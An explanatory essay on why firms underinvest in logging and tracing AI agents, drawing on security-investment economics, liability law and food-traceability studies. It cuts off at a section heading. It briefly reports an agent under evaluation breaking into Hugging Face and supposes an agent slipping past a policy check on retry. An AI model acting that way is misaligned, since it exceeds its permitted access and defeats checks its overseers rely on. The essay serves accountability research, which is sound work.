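# Why firms underinvest in tracing AI agents before incidents happen

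## What it means to trace an AI agent, and who pays for it

An AI agent is software in which a language model (a program trained on text to produce text) chooses actions and other programs carry them out. Firms use agents to answer customers, edit files, write code and make payments, often with nobody watching each step. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct what an agent did, in what context and on whose authority, from records that people can trust. A firm pays for those records while the agent is running normally. Most of their value comes later, if something goes wrong, and some of it goes to customers, other companies and courts. Economists generally expect firms to spend too little on things whose benefits are delayed, uncertain and partly received by others. Whether this applies to AI agents, and how strongly, depends on what the records contain, who holds them and who gains from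 them.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe an ordinary case. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient reports that the email contained private information meant for someone else. The company has to work out what happened, whether the agent broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues write that nobody can answer those questions with confidence for most agent systems now in use.

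### What the firm would need to have stored

The firm will usually have some record, such as a copy of the email and a log entry for the call to the email program. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions, which they call dimensions of auditability, that the stored data must meet before an auditor can defend a verdict.

*Action recoverability* concerns what happened. The log must record the relevant actions (tool calls, database queries, approvals, handoffs to other agents) in enough detail to be useful. If an entry reads only "database queried", without the query or the rows returned, the firm cannot tell which customer its agent looked up.

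*Lifecycle coverage* concerns the context around an agent's actions, such as blocked attempts, retries and approvals. Suppose the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the wording, and a member of staff approved the second attempt. If the record contains only the database query and the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the first attempt passed the check or the agent got past it on a retry. Gaps in the record are also ambiguous, since a missing approval may mean that nobody approved the email or that the software never logs approvals. Telling these apart remains an open measurement problem.

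*Policy checkability* means that someone can determine mechanically from the record whether the agent complied with a stated rule. *Responsibility attribution* requires the whole chain behind an action, from the user through the agent and any add-on or tool to the outside service. If one agent hands a task to a second, and the log contains only the second agent's request to a database, an auditor can identify the second agent but not whoever set the task. *Evidence integrity* is the record's resistance to tampering, which varies by type of log. An ordinary database table is the weakest, because anyone with access can edit it. Logs that allow only additions are stronger. Logs in which a cryptographic code ties each entry to the one before are stronger still, because a later edit breaks the chain. Logs with a digital signature that an outsider can verify are the strongest. Without some integrity,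 the other four conditions are of little use, since a firm under suspicion could have edited the log.

The result most relevant to spending is that an auditor can check a policy only if the log entries that bear on it together contain every field the check requires. For example, to check the rule "the agent may email customer data outside the company only with prior human approval", an auditor needs the recipient, the class of data, and the approval. If none of the entries records the approval, the auditor can't tell whether the agent complied, and adding more entries without an approval field would not help. The auditor can't check any other rule that depends on approvals either.

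Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from the definitions. But it means the value of a log need not rise smoothly with the money spent on it. A firm that captures most of the fields a rule requires has paid most of the cost and still cannot settle the question.

The framework covers only rules that a machine can check, and the complaint about the email may not involve such a rule, because deciding whether a passage identifies a customer can take judgement. Managers and courts also rarely insist on mechanical certainty, and may infer an approval from a chat message or a colleague's memory. The five dimensions therefore set a high standard, and a firm that falls short may still reach a usable answer, though more slowly and with more room for dispute. Nian and colleagues have also not yet run a complete audit on a deployed system.

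A firm with plenty of logs can still fall short on tracing, mostly because engineers write logs to fix software. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives an example close to the case above. A tool history may show an investigator that a message went out, but not which user request authorized the recipient, which company policy permitted the message or whether it contained private data. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly find that detailed logs do not necessarily give sufficient evidence. They treat permission information as a separate thing to record, which the agent's identity cannot replace. Firms have their own reasons to pay for debugging data, but they have the least reason to pay for recording the fields that would settle a dispute with an outsider.

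### Capturing, keeping, linking and reading

Traceability on a firm's books is really four expenses, and they behave differently.

Capturing means recording the data, through code inside the agent or a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator might need, including the instructions given to the model, the outside material it read, its written reasoning, its outputs and actions, the exact model version, and the state of each tool before and after use. Capturing can add very little running time, only milliseconds per tool call in one test. The larger cost is probably the staff time spent deciding which fields matter and adding them.

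Keeping logs means storing them, protecting them from tampering, and deciding when to delete them. The model provider, the company that trains and hosts the model, has its own policy for the data it holds. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If the recipient of the email complains on day forty, the provider's records may be gone. Storing logs for longer takes more disk space and also creates a privacy risk, because they hold the same customer data that the agent leaked. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns against retaining everything for this reason. It recommends limiting the purposes logs are used for and who can access them, and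 having a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires. Ezell and colleagues recommend that firms keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer where an investigation or a risky use, such as handling purchases, justifies it.

Linking means joining records that different systems or firms hold, which requires shared identifiers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for persistent IDs that distinguish each running copy of an agent, plus a log of the full chain of actions and handoffs. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) divides linking for legal purposes into two parts, one link from the action to the agent and another from the agent to a person or company that a court can reach. Without the second link, even a complete record of an agent's actions could leave no one to sue. That link need not be public. In the Chinese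 national system that He and colleagues describe, one government agency holds the verified identity and another holds the connection to the agent, and the businesses dealing with the agent see neither.

The reading expense is the expense of paying for a person or a program to go through the material. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates it with an imagined bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the compliance team needs to know which model version was live, what its settings were and who approved it, and finds the answers scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

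A firm can wait to read the records until somebody complains, though it will then learn about problems late. It can also put off some of the work of linking records, if the identifiers exist. But it has to capture the records as the agent acts, and arrange to keep them before the shortest deletion period among the parties involved runs out.

### Who holds which part

No single company in the email case has the full set. The table shows the usual arrangement, but contracts vary and one company can fill several of these roles.

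| Party | Usually holds | Usually lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Text in and out of each model call, with time, session and account | What the agent then did with its tools |
| Agent's developer | Built-in instructions, the code joining model to tools, change history | Details of a particular run, unless the deployer shares them |
| Deployer (the firm using the agent) | Runtime logs, permissions, approvals, the staff member's request | The internal workings of the model and of outside services |
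| Tool owner (here, the email service) | The request it received, the account, the time | Who set the task, and why |
| Affected person | The harm and the visible sender | The model, session and account behind it |

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe the gap between the last row and the first. The affected party has the harmful message but can't identify the vendor's session, and the vendor has no efficient way to find that session among many others. They cite a 2026 incident in which an agent that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began reconstructing it, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity. Attribution came only when the two investigations connected. Chocron and colleagues grant that investigators can do this for individual incidents, but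 they worry about volume because each case needs its own negotiation across companies.

Better logs inside each firm do not close the gap by themselves. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a design for agents working across companies, in which the receiving organization keeps a signed log of every action it allows. Each entry records the agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool and a coded summary of the request. The design does not yet record who delegated to whom, which would be the most useful field in the email investigation.

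By mid-2026, guidance on agents roughly agreed on who should do what. Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own business, protect it from tampering and monitor it. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer should keep the trail coherent across companies. The guidance barely addresses who should pay for this work. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that without a joint record, each party is likely to point to another as responsible.

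### External costs, liability and insurance

An external cost is a loss that falls on someone other than the firm making the decision. The customer whose details went to a stranger may suffer fraud or embarrassment, but unless somebody makes the deployer pay for that harm, it won't count it when setting its logging budget. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the build-up of unverified risk from agents as an unpriced external cost.

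Tracing also benefits other firms. If a firm finds a flaw in its agent through its logs, every other company running the same agent gains from the repair without having helped pay for the logs. Economists call a good that benefits both its owner and others whom the owner cannot charge a partial public good. Hu and colleagues argue that in open marketplaces for agent add-ons, testing how the add-ons behave in combination benefits everyone but only the tester pays, so each party does best by spending nothing unless a rule requires it. This argument applies less strongly to records, because a firm benefits from its own logs, at least for debugging. Firms can therefore be expected to spend something on records, but less than would be worthwhile if everyone's gains counted.

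Liability law is the usual way to make firms bear the costs they impose on others. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the standard model. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, and *h* the harm. The socially best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, the firm pays *h* whenever it causes an accident, however much care it took. Its expected cost is therefore also *x + p(x)h*, so it chooses the socially best level of care. Under negligence, the firm pays only if it took less care than the court's standard. If the court sets that standard at the socially best level, the firm meets it because falling short would cost more.

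In the basic model, firms take the same care under strict liability and negligence. A court needs to observe only the harm to apply strict liability, but for negligence it must also observe the care the firm took and calculate the care it should have taken. For an AI agent, much of the evidence about care is in the deployer's own logs. Under either rule, the victim also has to find the injurer. Shavell notes that when injurers are hard to identify and pay for a harm *h* only with probability *q*, damages would have to rise to *h/q* to restore the incentive to take care. If victims could trace one harmful email in four, damages would have to be four times the harm.

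Record-keeping fits this model awkwardly because an approval step lowers *p(x)* directly, while a log lowers it only when somebody reads the log and fixes something. In the meantime, the log may raise *q*, the chance that the firm pays. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes using liability to make spending on verification and provenance (information on where an instruction or output came from) rational for deployers. But courts can impose liability only where someone can trace the harm, which already requires records.

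Insurance adds moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. In Shavell's account, the problem is mild if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly, because the premium then gives the firm the incentive that damages would have given. If the insurer cannot observe care, full cover would greatly weaken that incentive, so the typical policy leaves part of the loss with the firm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that moral hazard is typically worse in policies covering harm to others than in policies covering the buyer's own losses, since people who might get hurt themselves keep some reason to be careful. This applies to the misdirected email, which mainly harms others.

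### Why the records have to exist beforehand

A firm can buy a lock after a burglary, and it will protect against the next burglar as well as one bought earlier would have. After the email incident, the firm can likewise add an approval step, revoke the agent's access, hire investigators, or turn on better logging to help with the next incident. But it can no longer record the approval field for the email already sent.

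Nian and colleagues state two limits on what a firm can recover after an incident. Later analysis cannot restore a field that every log entry omitted and that left no trace elsewhere. If a firm signs its records only after the incident, the signature protects them from that moment on, but anyone could already have altered them.

Nian and colleagues tested one partial substitute, a method that hides statistical signals in the text agents produce so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In controlled settings with four to six agents, it assigned about 82 to 87 percent of the text units correctly. When the testers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was 21 to 25 percent, compared with about 4 percent at best for the alternatives. The method cannot check whether an agent followed a policy or repair a record that someone has altered. It is also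 a precaution that a firm has to take in advance, because the signals must be in place when the agents write.

Another option is to run the agent again, but *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) points out that the model name a customer requests may not correspond to a stable underlying model. Its test system therefore logs both the name requested and the name the provider reports. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent that is still running. An authorized party plants a distinctive phrase in something the agent will read, then asks the provider to search its logs for that phrase within a narrow time window. This can identify the account behind a scam in progress, but only if the provider has kept its logs and the agent is still running to read the phrase. It can't trace an agent that sent one email and shut down.

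## Models of one firm deciding how much to record

A firm has to decide what to record about its agent before it knows whether an incident will happen. Economists analyse such choices with a standard method they developed for computer security. The firm compares the cost of a precaution with how much it reduces the expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by its probability. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models a firm protecting a set of information, such as a customer list, and much of the later work builds on this model.

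### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb describe a firm's risk with three numbers. The loss *λ* is what a breach would cost the firm. The threat probability *t* is the chance that someone attempts a breach. The vulnerability *v* is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. They assume that the firm cannot change *λ* or *t*, so they combine them into a potential loss *L = tλ*. With no new spending, the expected loss is *vL*.

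The firm then spends an amount *z*. The breach probability function *S(z, v)* gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after that spending. Gordon and Loeb assume that *S(0, v) = v*, so the chance stays at *v* if the firm spends nothing, and that *S(z, 0) = 0*, so perfectly safe information stays safe. Each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. With enough money, the firm can bring the chance as close to zero as it likes.

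The firm's net benefit is the fall in its expected loss minus what it spent:

*[v − S(z, v)]L − z*

This is greatest at the spending level *z\** where

*−S_z(z\*, v)L = 1*

Here *S_z* is the rate at which the breach probability changes with spending. The firm keeps spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. If the first dollar reduces that loss by less than a dollar, the firm spends nothing.

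Calculating actual amounts requires assuming a particular function. Gordon and Loeb's first class is *S = v/(αz + 1)^β*, where *α* and *β* measure how productive the spending is. With *α* = 0.00001, *β* = 1, a potential loss of 400,000 dollars and a vulnerability of 0.5, the expected loss is 200,000 dollars. The best spending is about 41,000 dollars, which reduces the expected loss to about 141,000, and the firm rationally accepts what remains. At a vulnerability of 0.25 or less, it spends nothing.

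Their second class is *S = v^(αz+1)*. With these functions, highly vulnerable information becomes so expensive to protect that the firm spends nothing on it. For the same *α* and potential loss, spending is worthwhile only when vulnerability is between about 0.1 and 0.7.

### Where the 37% limit holds

For both classes, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best spending never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%. In the first class, the highest possible share is *(β/(β + 1))^(β+1)*, which is 25% when *β* = 1 and rises towards 1/*e* as *β* grows. In the second class, the share is *(ln x)/x*, where *x = −αvL ln v*, which peaks at 1/*e* when *x = e*.

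*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) extends the limit to every breach function that is log-convex and never rises with spending. Log-convex means that each further dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it. This is plausible if protections work independently and the firm buys the best-value ones first.

The proof uses the tangent to log *S* at the best spending level *z\**, where the breach probability is *p\**. The first-order condition gives this tangent a slope of *−1/(Lp\*)*. Because *S* is log-convex, log *S* lies on or above the tangent, so at zero spending *log v ≥ log p\* + z\*/(Lp\*)*. Let *y = z\*/(Lp\*)*, the ratio of spending to the expected loss that remains. The inequality then rearranges to *z\* ≤ vL · ye^(−y)*. Since *ye^(−y)* is at most 1/*e*, *z\** is at most *vL*/*e*.

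The 37% limit fails outside that family. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considers threats that a large enough budget can remove or nearly remove. He constructs functions that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and make it optimal to spend almost 50% of the expected loss. Without the requirement that the function's second derivative be continuous, the share can approach 100%. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and benefits, and finds that the original model generally understates what the defender should spend. Willemson also sees no reason to think Gordon and Loeb's two classes describe any real system. The 37% figure is therefore best treated as a consequence of certain curve shapes, and a firm would have to know its own curve before relying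 on it.

### Adding outsiders' losses

Gordon and Loeb count only the losses of the firm that spends the money. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) includes an extension by Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou, who add losses to others and examine how these change the most a firm should spend from society's point of view.

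Let *E* be the outsiders' potential loss, weighted by the threat probability in the same way as *L*. The best level of spending for society satisfies *−S_z(L + E) = 1*. A firm that ignores *E* spends less, stopping where *−S_z L = 1*. For the functions that obey the 37% limit, the limit becomes 37% of *v(L + E)*, an increase of 37% of the expected external loss.

The best amount to spend can rise by more than the ceiling does. In the example for the first class, a firm with a vulnerability of 0.25 and a potential loss of 400,000 spends nothing. If outsiders stand to lose another 400,000, the best spending for society is about 41,000, which is 41% of the outsiders' expected loss of 100,000. The firm would still spend nothing, because it counts only its own losses.

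There is some evidence that firms do leave *E* out. Gordon and colleagues interviewed senior executives responsible for security spending and found that they gave little or no consideration to external losses. The interviews were few and the executives were guarded, but the finding is consistent with what one would expect of managers who answer to shareholders.

### How records differ from protection

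In the Gordon–Loeb model, spending makes a breach less likely but doesn't change the loss from a breach. Records mostly reduce the loss from an incident and the chance of a repeat, rather than the chance of a first one. A log doesn't stop an agent from emailing customers' details to the wrong person, but the firm can use it to warn only the affected customers, shut down one faulty tool instead of the whole agent, and fix the fault before it causes a second incident.

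Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extend the model to spending that affects probability and loss together. In general terms, if *p(z)* is the yearly chance of an incident and *λ(z)* the loss, the firm should spend until

*−p′(z)λ(z) − p(z)λ′(z) = 1*

The first term is the value of preventing incidents, and the second is the value of making them less costly. For records, the first term is usually small. The second term contains *p*, so the safer a firm thinks its agent is, the less its records are worth to it. By this logic, a firm that has spent heavily on prevention has less reason to pay for traceability.

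The curve probably also has a different shape. Gordon and Loeb assume that even a small expenditure helps, but a small expenditure on records may not, given Nian and colleagues' point about missing fields. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their 37% limit does not hold when there are fixed costs, and a minimum set of fields acts like a fixed cost.

### A firm that can keep full records or none

In this invented example, a firm can keep either full records of its agent or none. Full records cost $150,000 a year. The chance of an incident is 2% a year either way. Without records, an incident costs the firm $5 million and outsiders $10 million. With records, it costs the firm $2 million and outsiders $4 million. The example leaves out liability for now, including the possibility that someone uses the records against the firm.

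Records save the firm 3 million if there is an incident. With a 2% chance of an incident each year, they are worth 60,000 a year to the firm, well below their cost of 150,000, so the firm does not record. Records would also save outsiders 6 million per incident, worth 120,000 a year. The total benefit of 180,000 exceeds the cost by 30,000, so society would gain if the firm recorded.

Now suppose the firm has an incident and raises its estimate to 8%. The private gain becomes 240,000, and the firm starts recording.

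| Estimated yearly chance of an incident | Gain to the firm | Gain to outsiders | Social gain | Result at a cost of 150,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 30,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 | Not worthwhile for anyone |
| 2% | 60,000 | 120,000 | 180,000 | Worthwhile for society, not for the firm |
| 5% | 150,000 | 300,000 | 450,000 | The firm breaks even |
| 8% | 240,000 | 480,000 | 720,000 | Worthwhile for both |

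Recording is worthwhile for society once the chance of an incident passes about 1.7%, but for the firm only once it passes 5%. The firm underinvests when the chance is between those two figures. Below about 1.7%, keeping no records is the right decision for society as well.

The socially right spending in this example also exceeds the 37% limit. At 2%, the expected loss to everyone is 300,000 a year, and the socially right spending is half of that. The limit doesn't hold here because the firm can't get a third of the benefit by buying a third of the records.

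The calculation leaves out repeat incidents. Suppose an unexplained fault sometimes causes a second incident of the same size, and records always prevent the second incident. The firm's private gain from keeping records rises, but at 2% it would not break even until repeats followed 90% of unexplained incidents. At most plausible values, including repeats doesn't change the firm's decision.

### What one incident should teach the firm

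Whether a jump from 2% to 8% is reasonable depends on how unsure the firm was before the incident. Suppose it thinks there is a one in 13 chance that its agent has a serious fault, which would make the yearly chance of an incident 14%. If the agent is sound, the chance is 1%. The firm's overall estimate is therefore 2%. An incident is fourteen times as likely with a faulty agent, so after one occurs, the odds of a fault rise from 1:12 to 14:12. If the firm has not yet repaired anything, its new estimate of the yearly chance of an incident is 8%.

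A firm with long experience that was sure of the 2% would barely revise it after a single bad event. Firms are new to running agents and have little history to weigh against such an event, so a large revision is easier to defend for them than for a fire insurer.

The danger itself may also rise after an incident. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) replaces the constant threat with attacks that come in bursts. Each attack raises the rate of further attacks, and the effect then fades. In the model, a firm does better by adjusting its spending as attacks arrive than by fixing a budget in advance. The evidence for clustering comes from cyberattacks and data breaches. Agent incidents might cluster for a different reason, because a design fault can keep causing them until somebody finds it, but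 this is a guess.

### The rational case for waiting

Some firms may deliberately postpone an investment. In 2003, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn argued that this can be rational, using real options theory, a way of valuing the ability to postpone a decision. Gordon and colleagues restate their invented example, in which a company can hire security consultants for the rest of the year for a non-refundable 1 million. The consultants will save it either 40,000 or 200,000 a month, with equal probability, and the company will know which after one month.

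If the company hires them at once, the expected saving over twelve months is 1.44 million, for a net gain of 440,000. If it waits a month, it will hire them only if the figure turns out to be 200,000. It then gains 1.2 million half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 600,000, which is 160,000 more than it gains by hiring at once. The value of waiting increases with uncertainty about the payoff and with the share of the cost that the company could not recover.

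I would expect this argument to explain delays in buying expensive security systems better than it explains missing agent records.

Its main assumption is that the company learns the truth after a month whether or not it hires anyone. A firm without records learns much less by waiting, because it loses the evidence about the first incident and may never know whether the cause was a lasting fault or a fluke.

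In the base example, most of the value of this forfeited evidence is already counted in the 3 million that records would have saved the firm and the 6 million they would have saved outsiders. The rest is the value of knowing more about the agent. After an unexplained incident, the firm has to act on an estimate of 8%. Records might have shown whether the true figure was 14% or 1%, and so whether further recording was worth paying for. That knowledge would be worth about 55,000 a year after the incident. But the chance of an incident in any year is only 2%, so ten years' use of the knowledge would add about 11,000 to the 60,000 annual gain. Counting the lost evidence weakens the case for waiting, but does not make recording profitable for this firm.

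Waiting for an incident also takes far longer than a month. If the chance of an incident is 2% a year, the average wait is fifty years, and a year without one lowers the firm's estimate of that chance only from 2% to about 1.9%.

Most importantly, the firm in the base example pays for records by the year and can cancel. Gordon and colleagues note that a firm has no reason to defer an investment it can fully reverse. A firm that put the chance at 6% would gain 30,000 a year by recording and would learn at least as much about its agent as it would by waiting. The option to wait has real value only if much of the cost is sunk, for instance if engineers must rebuild the agent to capture approvals and the firm expects to replace it soon. A firm that put the chance at 2% would go without records simply because most of the benefit goes to others.

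Information from outside the firm can shorten the wait. In the consultants example, Gordon and colleagues show that a signal from other companies that is right 85% of the time raises the value of acting on it immediately to 646,000, compared with 600,000 for waiting. Acting immediately is worth more than waiting only if the signal is right more than 72% of the time.

### Underrating what has not happened yet

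The behavioural explanation is that firms underrate events they have not experienced, then react strongly when one occurs. Security managers have little evidence to correct this because, as Gordon (2007) told a US congressional committee in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, nobody can observe the losses that good security prevented.

The best evidence comes from natural disasters, where researchers can know the risk independently. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) studied American flood insurance, whose price does not depend on whether a home has flooded. After a flood, the share of homeowners with insurance rose by as much as 9%, then declined, and the effect was gone after nine years. Most communities had decades of flood records, so one more flood added very little information about the risk. Gallagher found that people who used all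 of that history would not have behaved this way. Residents may have forgotten earlier floods, newcomers may not have known about them, or people may have judged the risk by how easily examples came to mind.

Professionals react similarly. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks*, found that managers of firms near a hurricane's path held more cash afterwards, although their actual risk had not changed. The effect wore off. Alok, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk*, found that fund managers in a disaster region avoided shares of firms there more than distant managers did, and attributed this to the vividness of the event rather than better information.

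Both accounts predict that a firm will record more after an incident, so observing an increase can't show which is right. Gordon and colleagues report such increases in security spending. A later decline wouldn't settle the question either, because a rational firm might also cut back. In the example of the possibly faulty agent, seven years without an incident would bring the firm's estimate back below 5%, and it would stop recording. Gallagher could rule out that people were using all the evidence only because the flood history was so long, and agents have no comparable history.

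Incidents at other firms would make a better test. If another company running the same agent in the same way has an incident, a rational firm should revise its estimate nearly as much as if the incident were its own. It should revise its estimate much less after an incident involving an unrelated agent. But in Gallagher's study, homeowners who saw a flood on local television bought more insurance whether or not the flooded town's flood history was similar to that of their own town.

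Drills could also test the behavioural account. Cai and Song (2015), in *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions*, had farmers play insurance games with simulated disasters. The games raised purchases of real weather insurance by 46% without changing how likely the farmers thought disasters were. If a simulated agent incident made firms start recording while their estimates stayed the same, that would support the behavioural account. The researcher would have to ask about expected losses as well as probabilities, because a drill might give a firm useful information by showing that it cannot reconstruct what happened. The options account predicts that firms will adopt logging sooner if they can cancel it than if it has a large sunk cost.

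The two accounts imply different remedies. If the true chance of an incident is 6% and the firm believes it is 2%, good statistics would be enough to make it record, because recording is in its own interest. Cai and Song found that telling farmers the probability of disaster had a strong effect, larger than that of the games when farmers received both. But if the true chance is 2%, the firm in the base example already has the correct estimate, and better information will not lead it to spend 150,000 for a gain of 60,000.

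## Models in which records expose a firm to liability

If someone sues over an incident, the records that helped the firm contain it can become evidence, and the firm does not know in advance whether they will help or hurt its defense. In the misdirected email example, the log might show that the approval step worked and that an outside tool changed the address afterwards. It might instead show that the approval step had failed forty times that month and nobody had looked into it.

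The liability rule affects whether records are more likely to expose a firm or clear it. Under negligence, a careful firm can use its records to prove its care, whereas under strict liability, records clear the firm only if they show that the harm came from another source.

Economists have studied both effects most closely in the food industry. *Liability and Traceability in Agri-Food Supply Chains* (Hobbs, 2006) describes how the Canadian meat company Maple Leaf Foods piloted DNA tracing for pork it sold in Japan, partly so that it could prove after a food scare that the bad meat was not its own. In Britain, a 1990 law required food retailers who pleaded due diligence to show that they had monitored their supplies or suppliers, so retailers formed closer relationships with suppliers. In the United States, worries about liability, confidentiality and privacy held back a national system for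 tracing cattle.

### The base example with liability added

Suppose the firm must pay the outsiders' whole loss if a court holds it liable. The chance of being held liable is 20% without records, because the outsiders can rarely prove their case, and 70% with records. The whole example, including these figures, is invented.

Without records, an incident costs the firm 5 million of its own losses plus 20% of the outsiders' 10 million, or 7 million. With records, it costs 2 million plus 70% of 4 million, or 4.8 million. Records save the firm 2.2 million per incident, compared with 3 million when nobody could sue. At a 2% yearly chance of an incident, the firm's gain shrinks from 60,000 to 44,000 a year, and records still cost 150,000. To break even, the firm would need a yearly chance of about 6.8%, up from 5%. Ignoring legal costs, society's gain is still 180,000, because damages only move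 money from the firm to the victims.

Records reduce the harm, and therefore the damages, but they also raise the chance that the firm is held liable. If that chance had stayed at 20%, records would have been worth 84,000 a year to the firm. The rise to 70% reduces that by 40,000. In general, the saving per incident in millions is *3 + 10a − 4b*, where *a* is the chance of liability without records and *b* the chance with them. When *a* is 20%, liability strengthens the incentive to keep records if *b* is below 50% and weakens it if *b* is above 50%.

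A firm under a negligence rule may also have some idea of what its records would show.

| What the firm expects the records to show | Chance of liability with records | Saving per incident | Yearly gain at 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| That it was careful | 0% | 5.0m | 100,000 |
| It thinks there is a 30% chance they would clear it | 70% | 2.2m | 44,000 |
| That it was careless | 100% | 1.0m | 20,000 |

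The careful firm gains five times as much from keeping records as the careless one, so a court that finds no records has some reason to suspect carelessness. Legal presumptions based on that suspicion can reverse the incentive not to keep records. But records cost 150,000, which is more than even the careful firm gains from them, so many firms without records will have been careful but found them too expensive.

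### Tracing blame along a chain of firms

When several firms contribute to a product, records also determine which of them pays. Pouliot and Sumner (2008), in *Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality*, model this for a supply chain of farms, consumers and the firms between them, which they call marketers. An earlier conference version, *Traceability, Liability and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (Sumner and Pouliot, 2006), gives the full algebra.

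Either a farm or a marketer can make the food unsafe. Each can lower the risk it creates by taking more care, with diminishing returns. Let *T_m* be the chance that a sick consumer can trace the food to a marketer, and *T_f* the chance that the marketer can then trace it to a farm. Under strict liability, a marketer that the consumer can identify pays the full damages *A*, even for contamination that began on a farm, unless it can trace the food to that farm and make the farm pay. A farm therefore pays for its own contamination with probability *T_m × T_f*.

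Marketers have a second reason to be careful, which is that consumers pay less for food if they expect to fall ill without compensation. But consumers observe only the average safety of all *M* marketers. If one marketer takes more care, the price rises by only 1/*M* of what the improvement is worth, and its competitors get the benefit too. Putting the two reasons together, a marketer adds care until the cost of a little more equals

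*(the fall in risk) × A × [T_m + (1 − T_m)/M]*

The part in square brackets is the share of the harm that the marketer takes into account. With a single marketer, the share is 100% however poor the tracing, since there is nobody else to blame. With tracing at 20%, it is about 25% for 15 marketers and just over 20% for 150. With tracing at 90%, it is about 90% in both cases. Better tracing therefore makes food safer by raising expected liability. Safety falls as the number of firms grows, especially where tracing is poor, because each firm has a smaller stake in the industry's reputation.

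The same formula holds for farms, with *T_m × T_f* in place of *T_m* and the number of farms in place of *M*. If consumers can trace only one marketer in five, farms face liability for only a fifth of the harm they cause, even if records between marketers and farms are perfect.

Both marketers and farms take more care when consumers can trace food to marketers more easily. When marketers can more easily trace it to farms, farms take more care and marketers simply pay less. Marketers therefore have a reason to demand records from their suppliers, and Sumner and Pouliot mention farmers' reports that some do.

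In the email case, the deployer corresponds to the marketer, and the model provider or tool owner corresponds to the farm. The deployer gains from records that let it pass blame upstream and loses from records that let the recipient trace the email to it. It would prefer to keep only the first kind, but a single log of the agent's tool calls may well do both.

This model differs from a firm's choice about its own logs in two ways. Sumner and Pouliot treat tracing as free and vary its level themselves rather than letting firms choose it, so they show how records affect safety but not whether a firm would pay for them. They also assume that farms and marketers create separate risks. Their counterexample is a farmer who sprays fruit too late and a marketer who could wash it but doesn't, which requires a rule for sharing the blame. Many agent incidents probably resemble this case, since the model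 makes a mistake and the deployer's approval step fails to catch it.

Court data collected by Sumner and Pouliot suggest that liability for food is weak in practice. By one estimate, there are between 0.09 and 0.45 legal cases for every 100,000 illnesses. In a sample of 175 American lawsuits resolved between 1987 and 1997, consumers received compensation in 31% of cases, and in almost 42% of those in which they identified a specific pathogen. Better evidence seems to help victims, though perhaps by less than the base example assumes. If records raised the chance of liability only from 20% to 42%, the firm in the example would gain 66,000 a year by recording, slightly more than it would if nobody could sue.

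Pouliot later doubted that tracing matters much in large incidents. In the slides for a 2011 talk, *On the Economics of Traceability* (Pouliot, 2011), he notes that food safety authorities investigate these incidents intensively and almost always identify the responsible firm. Records may clear an innocent firm after a small incident, but he doubts they do after a large one, because authorities and suppliers recall every related product as a precaution. He concludes that a competitive firm probably has no incentive to invest in tracing, since the price premium is small, the costs may be large, lawsuits become more likely and the gain from exoneration is slight.

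His point about large incidents is more hopeful for record-keeping. If investigators will find the firm anyway, its records can't make its position much worse. In the base example, a firm that is certain to pay with or without records saves 9 million per incident by recording, or 180,000 a year. This is the whole gain to society, so the firm would record. But investigators must be able to establish liability without the firm's records. After an agent incident, they may be able to identify the deployer without its logs, but not determine what went wrong. Identifying the deployer would be enough under strict liability, but often not under negligence.

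### When monitoring increases the expected fine

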